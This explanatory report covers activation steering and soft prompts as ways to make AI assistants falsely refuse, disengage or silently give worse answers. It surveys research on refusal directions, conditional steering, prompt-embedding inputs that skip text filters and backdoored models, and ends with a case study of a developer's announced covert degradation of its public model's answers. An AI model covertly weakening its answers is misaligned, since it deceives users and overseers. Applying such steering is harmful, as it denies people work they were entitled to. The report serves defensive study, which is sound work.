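# Steering attacks that degrade or disable AI assistants, and how to detect and block them

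## How a language model can be steered from the inside

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse some requests. People usually change an assistant's behaviour by rewording its instructions or retraining it. In activation steering, whoever controls the running model instead alters the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. This shifts the assistant's behaviour without changing the trained model. A related method feeds the model learned lists of numbers in place of words.

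Researchers developed both methods to make models more useful, but the same methods can make an assistant refuse harmless requests, break off conversations or give worse answers. The attacker might be an outsider or a company that helps run the assistant. The developer trained the model, the operator offers it to users, and the host runs the hardware. One company may be all three. Steering happens in the inference server, the software that loads the model and uses it to answer requests.

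### From text to activations

A model computes with numbers, so the server first converts text to numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to find the token's row in a table it learned in training. This row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the model's starting representation of the token. Such a list is called a vector, and you can picture it as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, each embedding contains 1,600 numbers.

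The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current assistants. If h is a token's vector when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

h_next = h + a + m

Attention computes the term a from the vectors of this token and all earlier ones. The model adds a to the token's own vector, and a small network computes the term m from the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next.

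The vectors at each layer are the model's activations, also called hidden states. Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. This additive design makes steering easy because, for the later layers, a vector added from outside is one more term in the sum. Attention also spreads the change, since every later token draws on the altered ones.

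A model's weights are the numbers that the developer fixed in training. They are stored in a file and stay the same from one request to the next, whereas the server computes activations afresh for each request and normally discards them afterwards. Steering changes the activations and not the weights, so an operator who compares the weight file with the developer's original will find no difference, even while someone is steering the model.

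### How a steering vector is made

Steering is older than chat assistants. Researchers working on image generators found that moving a model's internal representation along a certain direction made a generated face smile. Early work on text models searched for useful vectors by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train the models. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector by subtraction instead. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the result to the model's activations on the prompt "I hate you because", the continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. A wedding vector made the same way, added at the best layer, raised the share of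 GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore used hundreds of varied pairs, so that the accidental differences largely cancel. The standard procedure today follows that pattern. Take a set of prompts that shows some property and a set that lacks it, run the model on both, average the activations at layer l over each set, and subtract one average from the other:

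v = (mean activation over the first set) − (mean activation over the second set)

During use, the server adds the vector to the activations at that layer:

h' = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, h' is the steered activation, and λ is a number that sets the strength of the steering. Turner and colleagues compared the added vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

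Anyone using the formula still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength. The wedding vector already worked at the first layer, worked best around layer 6 and lost effect in later layers. Arditi and colleagues steered every token, including those in the prompt, while *Steering Llama 2* steered only the tokens after the prompt.

Most practical problems come from the strength, λ, which can't be interpreted without knowing the length of v. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves vectors at the length the subtraction gives them, while other researchers first scale v to length 1. Even among vectors of length 1, strengths do not carry over between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 100 on Google's Gemma 2 9B and only 2.5 on Meta's Llama 3 8B. An operator who finds "strength 5" in a steering file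 can therefore infer very little from it without knowing the length of v and which model it was set for.

A vector's effect also depends on the input. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points to evidence that a vector that works on some inputs may work less well, fail or even have the opposite effect on others. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several earlier works that found steering fragile and highly sensitive to strength.

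Much of the field takes for granted the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each high-level concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that moving further along it means more of the concept. Hewitt (2026) built a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, and whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) base their case for steering on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work. That claim seems a good reason to expect steering to succeed, but it doesn't justify inferring what a vector will do from its direction alone.

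Ostermann and colleagues describe two ways to get a vector besides subtraction. One is to optimise the vector directly for a wanted behaviour. The other is to pick it from a dictionary of features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the activations. Hewitt argues that optimised vectors steer better than vectors made by subtracting averages, and reduce quality less.

### The refusal direction

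The most important steering vector for protecting an assistant is the refusal direction, the direction in activation space along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers. Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They did this at each layer and at several token positions just before the reply, and kept the resulting direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. They found a usable direction in all 13 open chat models they tried, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

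As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose that activations at some layer average (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), and dividing by its length, 2, gives the unit direction v = (1, 0). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever an activation's first coordinate is at least 2, halfway between the two averages.

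A user now asks for a soup recipe, and the request lands at (1.2, 0.9). Its first coordinate is well below 2.0, so the model answers. With steering at λ = 1 the activation becomes

h' = (1.2, 0.9) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 0.9)

and the model refuses. The second coordinate has not moved. If it carries the subject of the request, the model still has the soup and can decline it by name, much as a model that Arditi and colleagues steered declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

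Any λ of 0.8 or above would have made the model refuse the soup request. A second harmless request at (0.7, 1.1) reaches only 1.7 on the first coordinate when λ = 1, so the model still answers it. Weak steering therefore makes the model refuse only some harmless requests, starting with those already near the boundary, much as an ordinary overcautious model would. If the attacker had kept the unscaled vector (2, 0), λ = 0.5 would have had the same effect as λ = 1 has here. The server could also add the vector only when the second coordinate falls in some range, so that users who ask about other subjects notice nothing. Steering that depends on a topic, a user or some other condition is called conditional steering.

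Real models have thousands of dimensions and no sharp threshold, and later layers keep processing the altered activation. A single refusal direction is also a simplification. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, covering dangerous requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and other reasons to decline. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, even for harmless requests. The style of the refusals differed more, ranging from citing a policy to asking for missing details. An attacker can therefore choose among several directions, some of which produce replies that do not read like safety refusals.

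*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, read at the user's instruction, from one for refusal, read just after it. They showed that under some jailbreaks, a model's activations still represent a request as harmful although the model no longer refuses it. If the separation also works in reverse, a steered model could refuse a request that its activations represent as harmless, and a monitor could look for that mismatch.

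### Soft prompts and prompt embeddings

Steering vectors enter a model partway through its layers, while soft prompts enter at the input. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the user's text. Ordinary text can only supply embeddings from the model's table, one row per token, but the layers above will process any vector of the right length, so the vectors in a soft prompt need not correspond to any words.

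Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the method in this form in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They froze all the model's weights, put a few adjustable vectors in front of the embedded text, and trained only those vectors by gradient descent until the model gave the right outputs on a task. A five-vector soft prompt for the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters, contains 20,480 adjustable numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, soft prompts for that model matched the results of retraining all its weights.

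Soft prompts are hard to read. Lester and colleagues looked for the vocabulary entries nearest to the vectors they had learned. When they had started a vector from the name of an answer category, that name often remained among the nearest entries, but they could not otherwise interpret the prompts. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual of a widely used library for adapting models, lists this difficulty as the method's drawback. Because a soft prompt is a table of decimals, a person cannot read a malicious one and object to it, as they could with a text prompt.

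A user can submit a soft prompt to a server only if the server accepts prompt embeddings, which are input supplied as vectors instead of text. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a page in the manual for the popular open-source inference server vLLM, explains how to send them in a request, alone or interleaved with ordinary text. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for its Dynamo serving software shows that the server checks the format and size of such a request, then sends the vectors straight to the model's layers, skipping tokenization and the embedding table. A filter that checks only text therefore can't inspect the vectors. vLLM leaves the feature off by default and advises operators to enable it only for trusted users.

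Prompt embeddings and soft prompts are easily confused. Prompt embeddings are a form of input, and may be harmless text that the sender has converted in advance. A soft prompt is learned content, which may arrive as prompt embeddings or load from a file along with the model.

### How these methods differ from retraining

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, changing some or all of its weights. Because this takes a lot of computing resources, practitioners often train a small add-on instead. The best-known kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and inserts small trained matrices into each layer. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of values to train by a factor of 10,000. A LoRA add-on, or adapter, changes the function each layer computes, so its effect varies with the input, whereas a plain steering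 vector adds the same numbers whatever the input.

| Method | What it changes | Where the change sits | Readable by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | The words the model receives | In the request or the operator's standing instructions | Yes |
| Soft prompt | The vectors at the model's input | In a small file or the request | No |
| Steering vector | Activations at one or more layers | In a small file, the server's settings or the request | No |
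| LoRA adapter | The computation in each adapted layer | In a separate adapter file | No |
| Full fine-tuning | The weights themselves | In a new copy of the model | No |

Ostermann and colleagues compare a model to a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. They list reversibility as one of steering's main advantages, because removing the vector immediately restores the original behaviour. A defender who finds the vector can therefore recover quickly, but an attacker can remove it just as quickly and leave no trace of it in the model file.

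*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that, to first order, a small update to a model's weights has about the same effect as a suitable shift in its activations, so the two are less distinct than the table suggests. In the paper's experiments, interventions trained on this principle came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. The equivalence may fail for large changes, but when changes are small, an assistant's behaviour alone may not reveal whether somebody steered it or retrained it.

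### Three ways to make an assistant worse

An assistant makes a false refusal when it refuses a harmless request. For example, a pharmacist might ask which painkillers interact with a blood thinner, and the assistant says it cannot give medical information. The user at least knows something went wrong, though probably not why.

Disengagement means that the assistant ends or abandons a conversation or task it could have continued. For example, a chat assistant might end a conversation after two messages, or a coding agent might stop halfway through a job and return unfinished work. Some assistants end conversations for legitimate reasons, such as abuse, so a single case is weak evidence of an attack.

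Silent degradation, in which someone deliberately makes the answers worse without telling the user, is the hardest of the three to notice. The assistant still replies politely and at the usual length, but its code misses cases it would normally handle or its advice turns vague. The user sees no error message and usually has no better answer to compare with.

The definition of silent degradation includes intent because a drop in quality can also be a side effect of well-meant steering. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an open model from Meta, away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score (lower is better) rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3, disfluency rose only slightly, from 6.3 to 6.7.

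Steering can also remove safeguards, since erasing a model's refusal direction leads it to comply with harmful requests. This is a separate problem with its own large literature.

### Why servers support steering at all

Steering has many legitimate uses, so leaving it out of the software to stop attackers would also take it away from everyone else. Ostermann and colleagues collect studies in which steering made models more truthful and less prone to flattering users, set tone and formality, and switched the language of a reply. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for its NIM serving software also lists ordinary uses for prompt embeddings, such as caching frequent inputs and keeping sensitive text off the server.

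Steering appeals to companies mainly because it is fast. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source IBM plug-in for reading and altering activations in the vLLM server, which doesn't allow either by itself. They argue that a provider who finds a fault in a live model needs a way to patch it in place, because taking the model down for retraining would disrupt everyone who depends on it. The plug-in supports steering, and a single request can override the steering vector and its strength. Operators can also use much of the same machinery to read activations without changing them, to detect attacks hidden in documents or flag likely fabrications.

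Other tools offer similar controls. Debian's manual page for the server of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, lists an option to load a steering vector, which it calls a "control vector". vllm-lens, a vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference, sends steering vectors to a vLLM server over HTTP and connects to Inspect, a framework for testing models.

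Some operators may steer for safety. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, trained a system that pushes activations towards refusal when a user tries a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's training) and leaves harmless requests alone. Across three models and six families of jailbreak, most attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. They built it partly because the simple defence, h' = h + λv with the refusal direction as v, treats every request alike, so raising λ makes refusal more likely on any input. If an operator has installed that simple defence, an attacker can cause false refusals just by raising λ. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering complicates attribution and accountability in deployed systems because it takes effect at run time, without changing the weights.

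## What steering has been shown to do to a working assistant

Few researchers have steered a model to make it less useful. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as how refusal works or why steering weakens safeguards. There is good evidence that steering can cause false refusals, less complete evidence that it lowers the quality of answers, and almost none that it makes an assistant disengage.

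### Refusing harmless requests

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues gave each of 13 open chat models 100 harmless instructions, picked at random from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests such as writing a Memorial Day speech. The models normally answered, but they began refusing when the researchers added the refusal direction to the activations at one layer. The researchers kept the vector at its natural length, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, so adding it moved a typical harmless request to about where the harmful ones lie.

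The paper charts each model's refusal rate without printing the numbers. The result also owes something to how the researchers chose the directions. They scored each candidate with

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens that usually open its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Above zero, a refusal is more likely than an answer. They discarded any direction that failed to push the average score above zero on 32 harmless validation prompts, so it is no surprise that the survivors cause refusals. The real finding is that they also worked on requests outside the selection set.

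The attack is cheap for anyone who has the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues estimated that finding the direction and removing it from a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 in computing. Adding the direction should cost about as much. But an attacker who wants to use it against other people's conversations also needs a way to change activations on the server those people are using.

An attacker would not need a list of harmful requests to find a steering vector. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes vectors found without examples of any target behaviour. Some of them stopped a model from refusing. Subtracting one of these vectors made the model refuse prompts such as "How do I tie my shoes?"

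These experiments mostly used short exchanges. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still extracts the refusal direction by Arditi's method, using 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, each a single message under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Commercial assistants often have pages of instructions and long conversations, which may make a fixed vector more or less effective. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

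### Vectors made for another purpose

An operator can also cause false refusals by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none chosen for a connection with refusal. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 to six open models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters). They also measured how closely each vector aligned with the model's refusal direction.

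For harmless requests, they compared two vectors from opposite ends of that range on the Qwen models. One, built from answers that oppose LGBTQ rights, pointed partly along the refusal direction, and increasing its strength raised the false refusal rate "sharply". The self-awareness vector pointed partly the opposite way, and the same increase lowered the rate. Here too, the rates appear only in a chart.

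The paper's precise figures concern harmful requests. Depending on the vector, steering cut the success of simple jailbreaks by up to 50 percentage points or raised it by up to 57. To test whether alignment with the refusal direction explained the difference, Li and colleagues computed a slope for each vector:

slope = (success rate at strength 1.5 − success rate at strength −1.5) / 3

They then compared the slopes with the vectors' cosine similarity to the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed towards refusal, the more it suppressed a jailbreak that dictates the first sentence of the reply (correlations between −0.92 and −0.95). The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed this relationship only under the other two conditions.

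The size of the effect varied widely between models. In Qwen 32B, a 0.1 increase in a vector's cosine similarity was associated with a further drop of about 19 percentage points in jailbreak success per unit of steering strength, compared with less than 4 points in Llama 2 7B. Each comparison used only nine vectors, but the pattern recurs across models, which makes the two-vector result on harmless requests easier to believe. It also suggests that larger models may be more sensitive, although the four Qwen sizes are the only comparison within one family.

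A vector's overlap with the refusal direction explains part of its effect on jailbreak success. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along that direction, the average effect shrank by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models. A vector can therefore pass a check against the refusal direction and still change what the model refuses.

Promptfoo's *Steering Vector Safety Gap*, an entry in a public catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, lists the paper's false refusals as a "denial of utility" and gives a figure of "up to a 50% shift in refusal rates". The text of the paper does not support that figure. Li and colleagues give 50% as the largest fall in jailbreak success, which concerns harmful requests. The entry also records no independent reproduction, so the 50% figure should not be used to estimate how many ordinary requests a steered assistant would refuse.

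A steering vector that accidentally overlaps with refusal can also make a model too compliant. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), steering made Qwen2.5 7B easier to jailbreak for every behaviour and every type of attack tested. An operator who installs a poorly chosen vector may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without seeing a rise in false refusals that would reveal the problem.

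### False refusal rates in numbers

The clearest printed figures come from steering in the opposite direction, as a developer might do to make a model refuse less. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies, reversed its sign, and used it to steer three open models. They then counted refusals on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts.

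| Model | False refusals without steering | False refusals with steering towards compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 9% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 1% |

With 100 prompts per model, the drop from 9% to 6% is a difference of three replies and could easily be chance. The drop for Gemma is much too large to be chance. Because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, the unreversed vector should raise the rate, but Xiong and colleagues did not report that test.

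To interpret a high refusal rate, an operator who suspects interference needs the model's normal rate on the same prompts. In the unsteered column, Gemma 7B refused 18 of 100 harmless requests and Llama 3 8B refused two, so a 15% rate would be a warning sign for Llama 3 8B but unremarkable for Gemma 7B.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the steering affected the model's word choices mainly in the first few tokens of the reply, where refusals and compliant answers diverge. The model then continued from whatever opening it had produced. If refusal steering works the same way, changing only the start of a reply could be enough to deny the user the whole answer.

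The number of refusals counted depends on what a researcher accepts as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and acknowledged that this method does not show whether a reply is coherent. Xiong and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise rejections. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, but the instructions printed in their paper list only three labels for replies: safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. None of these identifies a refusal of a harmless request, so it is unclear how they calculated the false refusal rate.

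*why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* shows how phrase matching can undercount refusals. It studies a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. The backdoor made the model answer ordinary requests with the sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The author subtracted a vector to remove the behaviour and counted how often that exact sentence still appeared. The count made the repair look more successful than it was, because some replies refused in other words. A monitor that searches for a fixed list of phrases will probably undercount in the same way, since different refusal directions produce different styles of refusal.

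### How strength trades against coherence

The soup request from the earlier two-dimensional example shows why strong steering damages answers. Its activation was (1.2, 0.9), with the second coordinate carrying the subject, and the steering vector was (1, 0). Transformers typically rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, so what matters is each coordinate's share of the total length:

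share of the subject = 0.9 / length of the steered activation

Without steering, the length is 1.5 and the share is 0.60. At λ = 1 the activation is (2.2, 0.9) and the share falls to 0.38, which may still be enough for the model to name the soup when it declines. At λ = 10 the activation is (11.2, 0.9) and the share is 0.08. The added vector then dominates the sum, so the later layers receive nearly the same input for almost any request. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of coordinates. As λ grows, the steered behaviour becomes more certain and the model has less of the request to work with.

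Very strong steering tends to be easy to notice, because the assistant repeats itself, produces nonsense or fixates on one subject. That may not matter to an attacker who only wants to disable the assistant. Degrading its answers without being noticed is harder, because the attacker needs a steering strength that spoils the content while leaving the prose fluent, and that strength differs between models and inputs.

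*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* describes steering that was meant to improve a model but also made it less accurate. Fine-tuning had raised the model's accuracy on a set of new facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering the model while it ran, at a strength of 2.0, brought its hallucinations (made-up claims) back down to their baseline level but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Steering during training instead, at a strength of 1.25, lowered hallucinations just as far and left accuracy at 79%.

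A vector chosen to make a model more reliable thus made the model lose more than half of what it had just learned. This shows that an operator can achieve exactly the intended effect and still seriously harm performance on a measure that nobody was trying to change. The figure measures accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the steered answers still read well enough to escape notice.

The damage also depends on the steering method. Tests of text prediction by Arditi and colleagues suggested that erasing a direction from the activations disturbed the model less than adding or subtracting a vector. An attacker who wants to cause refusals has to add a vector, because erasing the refusal direction reduces refusals. Refusal attacks may therefore be somewhat easier to detect from their side effects than attacks that remove safeguards. Chen and colleagues also report that steering every input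 harms performance on harmless tasks.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering on a live assistant took place in May 2024. Anthropic researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They held that feature at a very high value and let the public talk to the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", for about a day. It brought unrelated conversations round to the bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

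The demonstration showed that a company can steer a large commercial model for ordinary users, across almost any subject, without retraining it. Holding a feature at a fixed value differs slightly from adding the same vector everywhere, but both replace part of what the model computed with something the person in control chose.

The demonstration is limited evidence about attacks because Anthropic controlled the model and the servers, and told users what it had done. Anthropic had no need to hide the effect, and users could see at once that something was odd. The demonstration also did not measure false refusals or lost accuracy. Two years later, Anthropic used steering in the hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5.

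### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Developers often check a modified model with a multiple-choice exam because a program can mark it. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, found that such exams can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. The researchers had set out to help people who download "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has modified by removing the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have that word in their names, and any of them could also contain a backdoor.

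The researchers tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting hidden behaviour worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the backdoor's own trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. The warning about exams came from this work and applies equally to an operator checking whether somebody has steered a model to make it worse.

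Li and colleagues' results contain an example, although they drew a different conclusion from them. They tested their steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They concluded that steering preserved general ability. At a strength of 1.5, the vector that sharply raised false refusals in the Qwen models had these effects on MMLU:

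| Model | MMLU without steering | MMLU with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.4% |

An operator who relied on MMLU would have seen small changes in three models and a large improvement in the fourth, while the models were refusing more harmless requests. The TriviaQA scores for all four Qwen models match the unsteered scores to the decimal under every vector and strength reported, which raises doubt about whether the steering took effect in that test.

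Multiple-choice exams are forgiving for a simple reason. The model usually has to get one token right, the letter of the answer, and the mark changes only if steering pushes a wrong letter ahead of the right one. A written answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each produced from a steered activation and each feeding into the next. Suppose that steering gives every token a 1% chance of introducing a mistake. A one-letter answer then goes wrong 1% of the time. For a 300-token answer, the chance of at least one mistake is

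1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The real probabilities are not equal or independent, and a model can sometimes correct itself. Even so, the difference in length is enough to explain how a model can stop being useful while its exam score stays the same.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) write in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that most studies of steering vectors have used multiple-choice questions or toy tasks, leaving the effects on free-form text largely unexplored. They tested steering on summaries, trying to control topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Goyal and Daumé III, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, make a similar complaint about tests of specificity, meaning whether steering changes only the property it targets. They say a proper test should cover fluency and unrelated abilities, among other things. Claims that steering barely affects quality should therefore be checked against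 the tests used to support them, and an operator looking for silent degradation should read or grade complete answers.

### Making an assistant leave

Nobody appears to have directly demonstrated that steering or a soft prompt can make an assistant end conversations it would otherwise have continued. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes a way to measure this choice, a "bail test" that asks a model partway through a conversation whether it wants to leave. One version presents the question as a wellbeing check and offers two symbols as answers, varying their order so that order alone does not decide the answer. The researchers then delete the question and the reply, and the conversation continues as before.

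Someone could run the bail test on the same conversations with and without steering and compare the answers. Even if the answers differed, steering might have made the model more likely to produce one symbol without making it more likely to abandon a real user, particularly if the assistant has no way to end a conversation. A more convincing test would give the model a working way to leave and count how often it left.

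Steering could plausibly make an assistant end a conversation. An assistant that has this ability uses it by producing particular output, much as it refuses by producing a particular opening, and steering can make some outputs more likely. But nobody seems to have published a steering direction for ending conversations, and the refusal direction is a poor substitute because a chat assistant can refuse repeatedly without ending the conversation.

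Refusing and leaving differ less for agents that carry out long tasks, because an agent that refuses one step may abandon the rest. The refusal experiments therefore suggest that inducing refusal could make agents disengage, although those experiments tested only single requests.

### Soft prompts as a means of attack

The most relevant soft-prompt research was done for purposes other than attacking assistants. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) optimises soft prompts to bring out abilities a model does not show by default, so that evaluators can judge what it can do. It suggests that the method could force a model to reveal abilities it is holding back. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) trains a soft prompt on a set of example texts, placing it where the system prompt would go, and then asks the model to put the learned instruction into words.

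Whoever trains a soft prompt chooses the target outputs, which could be refusals, careless code or vague advice. Since soft prompts can match full retraining on some tasks, they could probably also teach a model to do a task badly.

That inference does not show how long a harmful soft prompt would keep its influence as a conversation grew, or whether it could make answers worse on one subject while leaving the rest intact. Training such a prompt by gradient descent requires the weights of the target model or of a close copy. To use it against other people, an attacker must control the vectors placed before their text, for instance through a poisoned file that an operator loads. A user who can only submit prompt embeddings with their own requests will usually degrade only their own answers.

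### Where researchers have shown each effect

Nearly all the measurements come from open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, with full control over the activations. In the public examples from live services, Anthropic steered its own models.

| Effect | Shown on open-weight models | Shown on a live service | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Arditi and colleagues induced refusals of harmless requests in 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues raised false refusals in Qwen models with a vector made for another purpose. | No known measurement | That the same method works as well on today's largest commercial models and in long conversations |
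| Lower quality | Harabor and colleagues found damage to written answers that multiple-choice tests can miss. | Golden Gate Claude drifted to one subject; Anthropic later used steering in Claude Fable 5. | That an outsider could tune the loss finely enough to escape notice |
| Disengagement | No known demonstration | No known demonstration | That steering could make a chat assistant leave, or make an agent stop by refusing a step |
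| Harm through soft prompts | Soft prompts can teach a frozen model new behaviour, but the studies had other aims. | No known demonstration | That a soft prompt could cause refusals or poor answers |

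## The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard meant to make some answers worse without telling the people who received them. It announced the plan on 9 June 2026 and abandoned the hidden part the next day, after an outcry from AI researchers. This is the best-documented case of a developer choosing to silently degrade its own commercial assistant. Two years earlier, Anthropic had told the users of Golden Gate Claude what it had done to that model.

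### What Anthropic announced

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model in April, partly because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release.

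The launch post described classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests, in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Anthropic promised to tell the user every time this happened.

A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures. It concerned frontier LLM development, which means building the most capable large language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, so the original wording has to come from quotations published that week. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces all three paragraphs. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), published on 10 June, quotes a shorter extract that matches the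 same text.

Anthropic wrote that it had added interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. The last paragraph, which caused the outcry, began, "Unlike our interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts ..." Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken its answers using "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". Anthropic expected little other effect on the model's behaviour and added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests".

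Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison's extract contains the same figures, and Goldman (2026) reported the 0.03% in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a count of the requests the safeguard actually affected.

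If "traffic" means requests, which Anthropic did not specify, 0.03% is 3 in every 10,000. For the organisations concerned, the share could have been much larger. Suppose that 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the interventions. The safeguard would then have affected

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their requests. Companies that build language models probably send more requests than the average customer, which would lower that share.

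### A detector and an intervention

The safeguard needed a detector to decide whether a request concerned frontier LLM development, and an intervention to weaken the answer if it did. If the intervention is a steering vector, the usual formula gains one factor:

h' = h + gλv

The factor g is 1 when the detector flags a request and 0 when it doesn't, so this is conditional steering. Tests on ordinary questions would therefore show nothing wrong.

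The other two methods apply the same switch at different points in the system. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user cannot see. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes LoRA adapters and soft prompts, so the server might load a small add-on only for flagged requests.

Anthropic never disclosed which method it used, and the phrase "such as" leaves room for methods it did not name. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". This description fits a steering vector or an adapter better than an added instruction, but it doesn't prove that either was used. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic considered steering vectors practical in a commercial service. It is unknown whether any Fable 5 user received a steered answer.

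| | What Anthropic disclosed | What it did not disclose |
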